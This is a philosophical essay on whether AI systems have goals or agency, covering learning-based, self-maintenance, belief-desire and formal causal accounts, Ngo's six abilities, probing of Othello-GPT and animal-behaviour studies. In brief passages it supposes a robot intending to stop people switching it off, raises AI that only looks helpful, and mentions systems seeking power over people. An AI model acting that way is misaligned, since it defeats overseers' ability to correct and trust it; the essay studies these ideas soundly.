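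This is what Butlin means by instrumental behaviour, which he uses to define agency. On his definition, an agent responds selectively to its inputs because of a process that includes learning. Information about which inputs follow which outputs must influence that process, and the process must function to promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes. A system that has learned some things but behaves instrumentally for unrelated reasons doesn't qualify. For example, an engineer could program a robot with an efficient route through one maze. Each turn would serve the later ones, but only because the engineer had worked out the route in advance.

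The definition covers several ways of learning. R-Max, a model-based method, builds tables of where each action leads and how much reward each state brings, then searches ahead through them. Monte Carlo control plays many complete games and averages the total reward that followed each action, without representing where the actions lead. Systems that use either method count as agents, but a program that plans with a map supplied by its programmer does not, because it hasn't learned anything.

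In general, a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best doesn't have a goal either. Pulling a lever doesn't change the choices it faces next, so it has no later effects to exploit. This result is hard to accept. A person who tries the machines and settles on the most generous one surely wants money, and the program, unlike AlexNet, finds out what its choices bring, which seems to be the difference that matters. Perhaps the person's goal comes from the rest of her life, where money leads to other things, but then we are no longer judging her behaviour at the machines.

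### What the goal is supposed to be

Butlin uses this difference in learning to separate goals from functions. When selection or learning preserves a feature of a system because of an effect it had, producing that effect becomes the feature's function. The parts of AlexNet that help to recognise pandas have functions for this reason. Something can last because of its effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas knocks out anyone who comes to mend it, but knocking people out isn't the leak's function, because neither selection nor learning preserved it. A goal belongs to a whole system, because the whole system goes through an episode, and we can explain its steps by what they contribute to the result.

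In Butlin's cases the result is greater reward, and this causes some trouble, because we can learn from a system's history what it ought to do by the standard of its training without learning what it steers by. The robot vacuum described earlier was rewarded in training for collecting dust, but it steers by dark patches. By the standard of its training, it fails when it scrubs a spotless dark rug. But to predict what it will do in the next house, we should ignore the dust and look for dark patches. Trained networks do sometimes competently pursue something other than what their training rewarded.

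Butlin says he isn't describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual. The robot with the key shows how little his minimal kind of goal requires. Suppose its values have settled at 9 and 10 and the door then stops giving a reward. If the robot keeps learning at the same rate, it will fetch the key on six more passes before the key's value drops below the coin's. If its makers have frozen the values, it will keep fetching the key forever. It is still an agent in either case, because Butlin counts frozen systems as agents if their outputs come from the right sort of learning.

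Butlin argues that the important difference between DQN and AlexNet is why they respond as they do. Neither does much reasoning before it responds, so he objects that defining action instead by what happens inside a system at the moment of choice would make the two hard to separate. He later examined what it takes for a system to act for reasons, which concerns its internal states more directly.

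### A model trained on text and then by reward

In the first stage of its training, a language model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program corrects it with the word that actually came next. This is much like AlexNet's training. The prediction has no effect on what the model reads next. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so choosing words for what they make possible later could be useful. But the model hasn't learned to do this, because doing so made no difference in training. Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent.

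He treats some translation programs the same way, although they compare whole sentences before producing any output. In his view the sentence is the output, and the program doesn't choose it for its effect on the next input.

Reinforcement learning can make a model meet Butlin's definition, depending on what counts as one output, which the definition leaves unspecified. Suppose a model writes an answer, a person rates it, and an unrelated question follows. If each word is an output, the early words affect what the model reads when it writes the later ones, and the rating covers the whole sequence, so the model appears to qualify. If the whole answer is one output, as with the translated sentence, the answer has no effect on the next question, and the model is like the program that plays slot machines.

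This problem does not arise when developers train a model on long tasks with tools. A coding agent runs tests, reads the error message, edits a file and runs the tests again. Its reward depends on whether the tests pass in the end. Its commands change what it reads next, whichever way we count. On Butlin's account, a model with enough of this training has goals.

Butlin holds that a system becomes an agent gradually, as the right sort of learning comes to explain more of its outputs, so some of what a model does may not be action. A coding agent may read a file before changing it because it learned from text in which programmers describe doing so, because reward strengthened the tendency, or for both reasons. Its developers could investigate by comparing it with a copy saved before reinforcement learning began. The account is therefore partly testable for language models, though whether a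 given output counts as an action may be a matter of degree.

### Agents that keep themselves going

Other philosophers think that no amount of reward could give a network goals of its own, because the network has nothing to gain or lose. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) give three conditions for being an agent: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

Individuality means that the system itself marks the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them together. A robot is bolted together, but it too counts as one system mainly because a designer judges its performance as a whole. An observer who makes such a judgement must already be an individual, and if that also depended on an observer, the explanation would never end. A living cell is different because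 it makes the membrane that separates it from the water around it.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity and isn't only moved by outside forces. Barandiaran and colleagues caution that the system need not supply the energy for this activity. A gliding bird gets nearly all its energy from the wind, but it steers with slight movements of its wings. Normativity means that the system regulates its activity by some norm. A Parkinson's tremor begins in the patient's own body but doesn't serve to regulate anything.

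Together, the conditions define an agent as a self-maintaining organisation that helps to keep itself in existence by adjusting its exchanges with its environment. Even very simple models of protocells (chemical systems with some features of a living cell) meet this definition.

Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, also looks for the beginnings of agency in very simple organisms. His criterion is that the whole organism produces the behaviour in a coordinated way. Swimming, for example, is something a single-celled paramecium does as a whole, whereas digestion happens in a part of it. The organism need not be able to think about the standard by which it succeeds or fails. The philosopher Fulda similarly argues that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack a thinking agent's open-ended responsiveness to reasons. He concludes that agency does not require cognition.

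### Goals within goals

Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, extend the idea from cells to behaviour. They ground functions in how an organism works now, and object to grounding them in natural selection. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body depend on it to do so, and the heart depends on them in turn.

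They think habits can support each other in the same way. A habit maintains itself because doing something makes it easier to do again. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but a large web of habits that help sustain each other amounts to a way of life, which can go well or badly. The overall goal is to keep that way of life going, and more particular goals are temporary constraints on behaviour that serve this goal.

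They do not treat whatever state a system tends to settle into as its goal. If they did, no system could fail, because wherever it ended up would be its goal, and the goal of every living thing would be to die. A goal in their sense also disappears once the organism has met it, whereas a marble that settles at the bottom of a bowl stays there.

Their example is someone at a party who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. She needs both the drink and the glass. The drink could come from the fridge, a shop or a café, and if one fails she tries another. If all of them failed, the goal of having ginger ale would fail too, and she would have to find another way to achieve the goal it served, such as feeling at ease among her friends.

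Barandiaran and Rama turn this picture into a test that covers behaviour from beginning to end. The behaviour must start under the influence of the goal. If someone out for a walk finds a 50-euro note and bends down to pick it up, the bending is directed at the note, but the walk was not. While the behaviour lasts, the agent must be able to correct for disturbances and go round obstacles. How the behaviour stops matters most. After succeeding, the agent should move on to something else that fits its other goals. After failing, it should adjust its method, try another, or give up in a way that affects what it does next. A faulty washing machine that repeats its cycle endlessly does none of these.

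Barandiaran and Rama apply the test to a well-known mistake that babies make at around 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the baby watches. If a few seconds pass before the baby can search, it goes to A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a conflict between the habit of going to A and a fading memory of seeing the toy at B. The baby is still trying to get the toy. When experimenters moved the box at A during the approach, babies changed direction to follow it, and after searching in the wrong place they looked at the people around them more, which suggests that the result surprised them. So we can identify the mistake as a mismatch between things the baby itself is doing, without appealing to what babies evolved to do.

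### Why a trained network fails, and what might pass

A coding agent could do well on the behavioural parts of this test. It begins work because of a request, finds another way when a file is missing, revises a failed repair and stops when the tests pass. Barandiaran and Rama would still deny that it has goals of its own, because the goals it pursues ultimately come from a user and not from anything it must do to sustain itself. In their view, a robot that halts when a job is done may have reached the end of its instructions and be indifferent to the result.

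The facts about deployed models support this reading. When a coding agent fails, its weights don't change, and a company keeps paying for the electricity. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the file of weights, one running copy of the model, or the model together with the program and document that keep track of a task. Engineers choose whichever is convenient.

Reinforcement learning brings a network slightly closer to having goals on this view, since training preserves the weights that led to success and changes others. But a separate program makes those changes, and the network would stay intact if training stopped. A robot vacuum that drives to its dock when its battery is low does not qualify either. If it fails to get there, someone can still recharge it a year later, whereas a cell that runs out of energy loses the structure it would need to take in more.

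Barandiaran and colleagues say that their definition isn't restricted to living organisms, so an artefact could satisfy it. The most straightforward case would be a protocell that chemists built from scratch. A robot could also qualify if its habits faded without use and depended on one another so closely that behaving badly would destroy its ability to behave. Its makers would have started it off, but whether it continued to exist as that particular system would depend on what it did.

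This account explains well why failure matters to an animal. It has more difficulty explaining goals that work against survival. A salmon swims upriver to spawn and dies soon afterwards, and a prisoner on hunger strike may starve. Barandiaran and Rama can account for the prisoner, because their agents maintain a behavioural identity as well as a body, and she may be preserving the kind of person she is. This is much harder to say of the salmon. And if any goal that someone dies for counts as maintaining an identity, the claim that all goals serve self-maintenance may no longer rule anything out. An account based on natural selection can explain the salmon's goal, because salmon that spawned left descendants.

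Whether a system aims at something is also a different question from whether that thing matters to it. A chess program has nothing to lose, which may be a good reason not to pity it but is a weaker reason to deny that it is trying to take the queen.

### Goals that nobody gave it

The user's request is also central to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), but they don't want to exclude machines merely for not being alive or conscious. They accept that any autonomous system is directed at goals given to it by a designer or, metaphorically, by nature. They think an agent also forms new goals as it pursues those, and that its own past affects which ones it forms.

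A capuchin monkey needs food, and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then start cracking all kinds of objects that it has never seen another monkey try to open. Some octopuses have found that they catch more when they hunt alongside certain fish, and may go looking for those fish. Such goals depend on what the individual has learned and done, what it can do, and its environment. Its actions then change all three.

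Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil compare two systems from 2023 with this model. Coscientist used GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments, with tools for searching the web, reading manuals, running code and controlling laboratory equipment. It could affect the real world, but it had a fixed set of tools and started afresh after each experiment. The other system was a simulated town in which language models controlled the inhabitants. Each inhabitant began with a paragraph about its character and kept a growing record of what happened to it. The town's builders prompted one inhabitant to organise a Valentine's party. It invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and some of those who accepted changed their plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case for calling the inhabitants genuine agents within the simulation, although the builders did not claim this.

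They conclude that the language-model agents they examined are not yet agents in the real world, but that a system with the memory of the townspeople and the tools of Coscientist might be, particularly if it could learn or write new tools. Much of what they found missing was an engineering problem. They already noted that Voyager, which plays Minecraft, builds new skills from old ones. Models also perform better when their past attempts stay in their input.

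It is less clear when a goal counts as new. A coding agent that installs a missing library has a goal that nobody gave it, but it would drop that goal if the user cancelled the task. One test is whether a goal outlasts the one it came from. By this test, a monkey that learned to crack things open for food has a new goal only if it keeps cracking them when it is full. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil do not require this much, since they count plans and tasks among the new goals, but without some such requirement many ordinary computer agents would come close to meeting their standard for agency. Their view also implies that a system can have goals without being an agent, since it may have only the goals it was given.

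### Right behaviour, wrong origin

Imagine that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules form an exact copy of a living adult. Swampman, as philosophers call him, walks into town and orders lunch. On the view that goals are patterns in behaviour, he wants lunch, because no other description predicts his behaviour nearly as well. Butlin says that Swampman is not an agent at first, because none of his behaviour results from learning. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes the principle that many theorists of mental content apply to such cases. On this principle, a state has content only if the structures behind it exist because of a process, such as natural selection, that gives them functions, and it is not enough for them to be built correctly and stand in the right relations to the environment.

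Trained networks provide a more realistic version of the case. Engineers can use behavioural cloning to train a second network to imitate recordings of DQN's play. Butlin denies that this second network is an agent. Its moves do serve later ones, but it was trained only to match outputs to inputs, and the usefulness of its moves came from the recordings.

This is consistent, but copying raises a difficulty. If engineers copy DQN's weights to another computer, the copy presumably has the same goals as the original, although copying a file involves no learning. The mimic's behaviour also comes from DQN's learning, though less directly. Butlin could reply that a copied weight is there because of what it did for DQN, as an animal's heart is there because of what its ancestors' hearts did, whereas the mimic's weights are there because they reproduced a recording. Even so, it is hard to see why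 having goals should depend on how the weights were produced. A robot that learned by behavioural cloning and one that learned by reward could respond identically to every situation they ever meet, yet on this view only the second would have goals.

Self-maintenance accounts, by contrast, imply that Swampman has goals from the moment he exists, because he already breathes, digests and keeps himself going. They also imply that a machine made of motors and plastic and running on mains power would have no goals, even if it behaved exactly like him. Barandiaran and Rama focus on how a system is organised now, so on their view a system's origin could hardly rule out its having goals, though its make-up could.

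Swampman is a difficult case for van Lier and Muñoz-Gil because he seems to remember a childhood but has not yet learned or done anything as an individual. The inhabitants of the simulated town began in much the same position, with a written description of jobs and relationships from a life they had never lived, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil accepted this as a starting point. They would presumably accept Swampman's false memories too, and call him an agent once his own experiences began to change what he set out to do.

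The hardest case for the history account is a pair of networks with identical weights, one produced by reinforcement learning and the other by an extraordinary accident. Their histories explain why each network exists in that form, and may determine which of them can malfunction. But knowing which was which would not help someone decide whether to let one of them run a laboratory, because everything that will guide their behaviour from now on is the same in both.

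## The view that goals are internal states that guide action

The third kind of account looks for a system's goals among the things that currently guide its behaviour. On this account, a system has a goal only if some state inside it stands for an outcome and the system acts as it does because of that state. When a woman walks to the kitchen for a glass of water, some state in her head stands for getting the water, and without that state she would have stayed in her chair.

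The view comes close to counting a thermostat as having a goal. Its dial points to 20, and we could say that this setting represents a room at 20 degrees and makes the heating come on. Defenders usually reply that a goal has to work together with information about how to reach it. The woman knows where the water is, and if the kitchen tap were broken, she could use similar knowledge to find another. The thermostat has no information about what heating does. So the view needs two kinds of state, one that represents the outcome and one that represents how to reach it.

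### Acting on a belief and a desire

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave this idea its standard form in 1963. On his model, a person's reason for an action consists of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief that the action will satisfy it. For example, a woman goes to the kitchen because she wants water and believes there is some there. If she had believed the water was at the garden tap, she might have gone there instead, and if she hadn't been thirsty, she would have had no reason to get up.

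Davidson added that the belief and the desire must cause the action. Suppose a man visits his aunt every Sunday. He is fond of her, and he also hopes to inherit her house. Both give him a reason to go, and the visits look the same whichever reason he acts on. Davidson thought that only causation could explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it. The same question arises about an AI system that might be trying to help its user or only to look helpful.

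However, a desire can cause the desired outcome without making it intentional. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) repeats a well-known case in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous about the plan that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. His desire caused the death, but he didn't kill his uncle intentionally. Davidson discussed a similar case and doubted that anyone could specify how a desire must cause an action for the action to be intentional. Roughly, the desire has to work through a belief about means, and Louis's loss of control wasn't caused by a belief that it would kill his uncle.

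### Two systems that behave alike

In the earlier example, a robot can pick up a key, which lets it open a door worth 10, or a coin worth 1. A robot trained by Q-learning stores a value of 9 for the key and 1 for the coin, and takes the key. A second robot stores what each action leads to and what each result is worth. It works out at the start that the key leads to the door, that the door is worth 10, and that 0.9 × 10 is more than 1, so it also takes the key.

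Only the second robot has an internal state that represents the open door while it reaches for the key. The first robot's 9 would be the same if the reward had come from a treasure chest. Engineers call the first robot's kind of control model-free and the second's model-based. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* uses a maze to illustrate the practical advantage of a model: a system that knows the layout can plan a route by simulating it, and can switch to a new goal without trial and error.

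The two robots behave differently once the door stops giving a reward. Suppose we place each robot directly in front of the door until it learns of this change, then return it to the start. The planning robot takes the coin at once. The other still has a value of 9 stored for the key, and at the learning rate used earlier it will fetch the key four more times before that value drops below the coin's. Psychologists use a similar test on rats.

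Someone who thinks that goals are patterns in behaviour can accept all of this, since the test shows a difference in behaviour. To separate the two views, we need systems that would behave alike in every possible situation but work differently inside. A third robot could match the planning robot by looking up each move in an enormous table, which lists what the planning robot would do after every possible series of observations. This robot also takes the coin when the door stops giving a reward, because the table has an entry for that case, but nothing in the robot works out where the key leads. On the internal view, it has no goals, though its moves reflect the goals of the planning robot.

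One objection is that no such robot could exist, since a table covering every series of a hundred yes-or-no observations would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10³⁰. Any real system that copes with so many situations must use a more compact method, and an internal model is one. But this supports the internal view at least as much as it weakens it. If real systems can behave flexibly only because of what is inside them, their behaviour may be good evidence of goals without constituting them.

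Ordinary judgement also seems to take mechanism into account. An observer can measure how efficiently a robot solves a maze by counting its moves, without seeing its program. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* found that people also consider the program when they judge such robots. This finding describes how people use the concept of an agent, so it is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks the concept is confused.

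Agents that fail at their goals provide a better argument for this view. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that behavioural accounts have trouble with systems that try to do something without choosing the best means. A chess beginner who loses every game is still trying to win. MacDermott and colleagues' measure allows for random mistakes, but the beginner may be following a bad rule, such as always trading a rook for a bishop. Someone who saw only his moves could think he wanted to get rid of his rooks. If we could see that he considers several moves and picks the one he thinks will help him win, we would know that he was trying to win, even if he chose badly.

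### Acting for reasons

Butlin's earlier work gave conditions for minimal agency that depend on how a system learned. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners in general meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of a more demanding kind, which we may reasonably call acting for reasons. Both of the robots that learned about the key would therefore be agents, but only the planning robot would take the key for a reason.

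An environment has rules about which state follows which action. A model-based learner represents these rules and how good the various states are, and uses both to choose its actions. Given the robot's goal, the fact that the key leads to the open door counts in favour of picking it up. The robot represents this fact and acts on it, so on this argument it acts for a reason. This clearly resembles Davidson's model, with the rules in the role of beliefs and the values of states in the role of desires.

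Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this is only what psychologists call goal-directed control, and that philosophers in Davidson's tradition mean more by a reason. He worries about calculations that go on inside an agent but don't belong to it as a whole. For example, when someone reaches for a cup, parts of her brain may calculate the results of possible movements. She can't reflect on these calculations or experience them, and they don't seem to be her reasons.

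Dung therefore requires beliefs, in a sense he takes from Newen and Starzak. The system's information must be separate enough from its motives to combine with different ones. It must also have some structure, typically with elements that stand for objects or properties, and it must change in response to new evidence. A robot that could use its information about the door only to earn the reward of 10, and never to let in a visitor, would not have beliefs in this sense. Dung thinks that some present or near-future model-based systems might have them. He holds that beliefs, together with the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them, are sufficient for acting intentionally, but he leaves open whether both are necessary.

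The requirement about beliefs makes sense because separable information lets an agent put old knowledge to new uses. Reflection seems less important for having a goal. A two-year-old who drags a chair across the kitchen to reach the biscuits has a reason for moving the chair, though she probably can't consider whether it is a good one. Learning to question her reasons would give her an important new ability, but she already has the goal of getting the biscuits without it.

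*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) gives another definition, on which the essential property of any agent is the ability to model the outcomes its actions would have. By this definition, the robot with the stored values is not even a minimal agent. The disagreement is partly about the word "agent", since Butlin also thinks the planning robot can do something the stored-value robot can't.

### Ngo's six abilities

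Ngo asked when an AI system would have goals of its own, as opposed to being good at what its designers built it to do. He thought the game-playing networks of the time were probably competent in the way insects are, without understanding what they were competent at. An insect can do its part in a complex colony without knowing what the colony is for, because evolution gave it the right instincts. Ngo suggested that six abilities make up goal-directed agency.

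| Ability | What the system does with it | What a system without it might be like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | A physics model with a detailed picture of the world that leaves out the model itself |
| Planning | Considers a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that considers only how to split a question into smaller ones |
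| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Someone who keeps a promise whatever comes of it |
| Scale | Takes account of effects that are far away or in the distant future | A system that ignores everything outside the room |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | Someone torn between a diet and a cake |
| Flexibility | Changes its plan when circumstances change | A system that makes one plan at the start and never reconsiders it |

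Each of these comes in degrees, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. Ngo thought a satellite navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it chooses a different route when there is traffic, and that a pocket calculator probably has none of the six. He offered the list as a starting point and did not claim it was complete.

Planning and consequentialism together amount to choosing an action for what it will lead to, which is most of what beliefs and desires do in Davidson's account. Flexibility keeps that choice up to date. Scale seems unnecessary for having a goal, because a robot that only ever wants to open the door in front of it still has a goal. Ngo included scale because he was asking which systems might seek power over people, and a system with small goals would have less use for power. So a coding agent could score high on planning and flexibility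 during an hour's work, but very low on scale, and still literally be trying to fix the bug.

### A formal definition of intention

Ward and colleagues define mathematically what it means to act for an outcome. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make some other action just as good for the agent. For example, suppose Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer have that reason to water them.

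The formal version uses a causal model, which lists the agent's decision, the other relevant events and the agent's utility (how good the result is for it), and specifies how each depends on the others. Let π be the policy that the agent follows, π′ an alternative and U the utility. In the simplest case, the agent intends the outcome O if there is an alternative for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with O fixed as it would be under π]

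E stands for the expected, or average, value. If an agent acts for several outcomes at once, we fix a set of outcomes instead of one. The set must be small enough that leaving out any member would make the inequality false. The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome. If an outcome would have happened whatever the agent did, the agent did not intend to cause it.

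In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance. He knows the fire will also destroy Alice's car, parked nearby, but he doesn't care what happens to the car. To see how the definition works, suppose the insurance is worth 100 to Bob and the garage 40. Burning the garage brings him 100 − 40 = 60, and leaving it alone brings him 0.

Suppose the insurer would pay in any case. Then Bob would get 100 for doing nothing, which is more than 60, so he intended to get the insurance money. Now suppose instead that something would destroy Alice's car in any case. Doing nothing would still bring him 0, which is less than 60, so he did not intend to destroy the car. If we fix both outcomes, doing nothing brings him 100 again, but the insurance money alone is enough for that, and the rule about the smallest set excludes the car. (Some legal definitions of intent include side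 effects that the person was almost certain of. This one deliberately leaves them out.)

The rule about sets matters more when no single reason is enough. Suppose that Alice gives money to charity at a cost of 6, and gains 4 each from helping people, looking generous and getting a tax deduction, which leaves her 6 better off. If she were certain to get one of these benefits anyway, keeping her money would bring her only 4, so she would still give. If she were certain to get any two, keeping her money would bring her 8, so she would keep it. Every benefit therefore belongs to a smallest set of two, and she intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend that, because it belongs to no such set.

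The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee needs beans, a working machine, and nobody to switch it off on the way. If any of these were guaranteed, the robot could skip the step that secures it. So when it takes those steps to get the coffee, it intends each of them, including preventing people from switching it off.

This definition depends on the agent's own causal model. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and his uncle were different people, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. The definition therefore assumes that an AI system has a causal model and uses it to choose well. Researchers usually can't read such a model, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies only on behaviour. The researcher guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree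 if the system makes the best choice after every such intervention, changes its policy only when it gains by doing so, and uses the same causal model that the researcher uses to describe the situation.

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on GPT-4. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin for a suspected heart attack, the model said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the test, it had intended to get the user to seek medical help, which seems right. In another trial, a user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making an explosive, and the model translated them. When the user added that he already knew how to make it, and named the explosive, the model refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives.

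Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, which would put it in the same position as Louis. Or it may have recognised their purpose all along, and the name led it to prioritise being harmless over being helpful. The replies fit both explanations. The behavioural version was meant to avoid looking inside the system, but interpreting its result requires knowing how the system represented the situation. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models use causal models in the way the definition requires.

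### Whether language models have the right states

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, divide the question about language models in two. They ask whether the models have internal representations of the world, and whether they have stable dispositions to act. Most theories of belief and desire require some combination of the two. On representation, they collect five conditions from rival philosophical theories:

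- Information: the internal states carry information about the world.
- Causal power: the states affect what the system does.
- Reasoning: they affect it in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning.
- Structure: the relations between the states mirror the relations between the things they stand for.
- Selection: the states come from a process, such as evolution, that gives them a function.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". The researchers never described the rules or the board, but the network learned to produce mostly legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from its internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activity carried information about the board.

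The probe might have worked out the board itself from traces of earlier moves. To rule this out, the researchers edited the network's activity to match a board with one piece changed. The network's predictions changed to suit the edited board, even where this made them illegal on the real one, which is evidence of causal power. Two other results bear on reasoning. The network could handle boards that no legal game could reach, and when the researchers excluded from its training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, it did equally well on those games.

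As evidence of structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite other experiments with GPT-3, which had learned only from text. After it was given some shades of red paired with the numbers that computers use for colours, it could match names to numbers for shades of blue. This suggests that the relations between its colour concepts resemble the relations between the colours. As evidence of selection, they point out that training preserves weights that reduce errors. Goldstein and Levinstein do not think it matters that training changes weights in a chosen direction while mutations are random.

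Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust representations, but they acknowledge some contrary evidence. Lin and colleagues argued in 2024 that Othello-GPT uses thousands of separate rules of thumb to get from the board to its moves. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make its behaviour less like that of a creature with a mind, which we would expect to use a few general principles.

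The evidence from Othello-GPT also concerns only the belief half of Davidson's model. It shows that the network tracks the current state of the board. It does not show that anything in the network represents how the board should end up, and a system does not need to represent winning in order to predict legal moves.

Goldstein and Levinstein reach no verdict on whether models have dispositions to act. Coding agents are good evidence in favour, since they break a task into parts, run tests and revise plans that fail. On the other side, users supply the goals, and agents typically carry nothing over from one session to the next. Training may also leave a model with a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious problem, because if rewording a request makes a model behave quite differently, it is hard to see all its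 behaviour as serving one aim.

They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so the one playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model wrote yesterday. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour. The first reply is plausible for long tasks but needs some limit, because if every change in behaviour counted as a new agent, no amount of instability could be evidence against a goal. The second is a claim about what is inside the model, and Goldstein and Levinstein expect such questions to become easier to answer because researchers have complete access to a network's internal activity.

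The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reach a more confident conclusion in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They argue that language models have beliefs and desires because the models can answer questions and make suggestions, and they do not first consult theories of representation. This has some appeal, because people do not consult such a theory before concluding that a neighbour who gives directions to the station believes the station is there.

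The difficulty is what "answer" means. A recorded message answers a caller's question about opening hours, and a telephone menu suggests pressing 1, but neither believes or wants anything. If we say that the model answers in the full sense, as the neighbour does, we have already assumed that it has the beliefs in question. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a language model, unlike a recording, deals with follow-up questions and corrections. This difference makes the comparison with the neighbour much better. But someone who suspects that the model is a vast store of rules of thumb will want to know how it does this, and finding out takes the kind of evidence that Goldstein and Levinstein collect.

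### Goals with no place of their own

Goals were easy to find in some older software because programmers built "belief-desire-intention" agents that stored them as explicit symbols. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* contrasts these agents with today's large models, in which learned patterns of numbers and changing lists of tasks only approximate such a structure. Nobody writes a goal such as "open the door" into a trained network, and its goals, if it has any, may be spread over millions of weights that also do other things.

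Rajcic and Søgaard object that probing for goals assumes we can list and specify the possible goals. Researchers train a probe to detect something they have already labelled. If a network has a goal that nobody has labelled, the probe may detect nothing, or may detect the closest goal on the researchers' list.

This makes the search harder, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to find. The view requires a state that plays a certain role, and that state need not occupy a separate part of the system. We wouldn't expect to find a single brain cell for wanting a glass of water. Ngo made a similar point about a well-known definition by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires a system to search for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective. He asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Researchers also have methods that don't need a list of candidates.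 Sparse autoencoders, for example, break a network's activity into many features without using labels, though people still have to work out what each feature stands for.

Defenders of the view who reply that a goal is spread through the whole network, but mean only that the network behaves as if it had the goal, have returned to the view that goals are patterns in behaviour. To avoid this, they need some way of altering the network's activity that would change which outcome it pursues and leave its knowledge and skills mostly intact. In the planning robot, changing the value of the open door from 10 to 0 sends the robot to the coin without changing what it knows about keys. There may be no such change for a network made of thousands of rules of thumb. If there isn't, the internal view implies that the network has tendencies but no goal, even if an observer finds it useful to speak of one.

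### Stored goals that do nothing

A network may also contain information about an outcome without aiming at it. Suppose a user asks a language model to translate "Delete all the files" into French. A probe could probably detect the concept of deletion in the model's activity, and editing that activity might change the translation. So the model has a representation of deleting files and uses it, but only to choose French words. To count as a goal, the representation would have to make the model favour actions that lead to the files being deleted.

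*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper, replies to this objection by proposing tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the mere appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilises information about one. Requiring stability is useful because a passing thought about an outcome is not yet a goal. If a coding agent is trying to repair a program, we would expect it to return to the repair after a long, irrelevant error message. Researchers could disturb the state that seems to hold the goal, then check whether the system restores it and whether its actions deviate from the goal in the meantime. A representation that had no effect on the agent's actions would fail the test, since disturbing it would not change what the agent did.

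In a coding agent, the goal may be restored by the text of the user's request, which the model rereads on every call. The internal view can allow for this if it counts the text the model reads as part of the system, along with the network, much as a shopper may rely on a list to remember what to buy. To test what maintains the goal, researchers would then have to edit both the text and the network. If they changed the request halfway through and the agent continued with the original repair, something in its later notes or in the network's learned tendencies would be maintaining the original goal.

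In such experiments, an edit can push a network into a state it would never reach by itself, and its behaviour there may tell us little about how it normally works. The result is more convincing if the edit reproduces a state the network enters when given a different task, and if the agent then takes several suitable steps towards the new outcome instead of only mentioning it.

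## How intentional behaviour is told apart from instinctive behaviour

Researchers studying animal behaviour had to tell real aims from apparent ones long before anyone could edit a network's activity. They could rarely see what a brain was representing, so they looked for situations in which an animal that wanted an outcome would act differently from one with a ready-made response.

### The goose and the wasp

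When an egg rolls out of a greylag goose's nest, the goose seems to want it back. She stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the far side of the egg and draws it towards her, moving her bill from side to side, which stops the egg from slipping away. In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, two founders of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), reported that if the egg disappeared halfway, the goose usually carried on drawing her empty bill all the way to the nest.

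When there was no egg to touch, the goose stopped making the sideways movements but still finished the pull. Feedback from the egg was therefore guiding the sideways movements, while the pull needed the egg only to start. A goose that was pulling in order to get the egg home would have had no reason to finish once the egg was gone.

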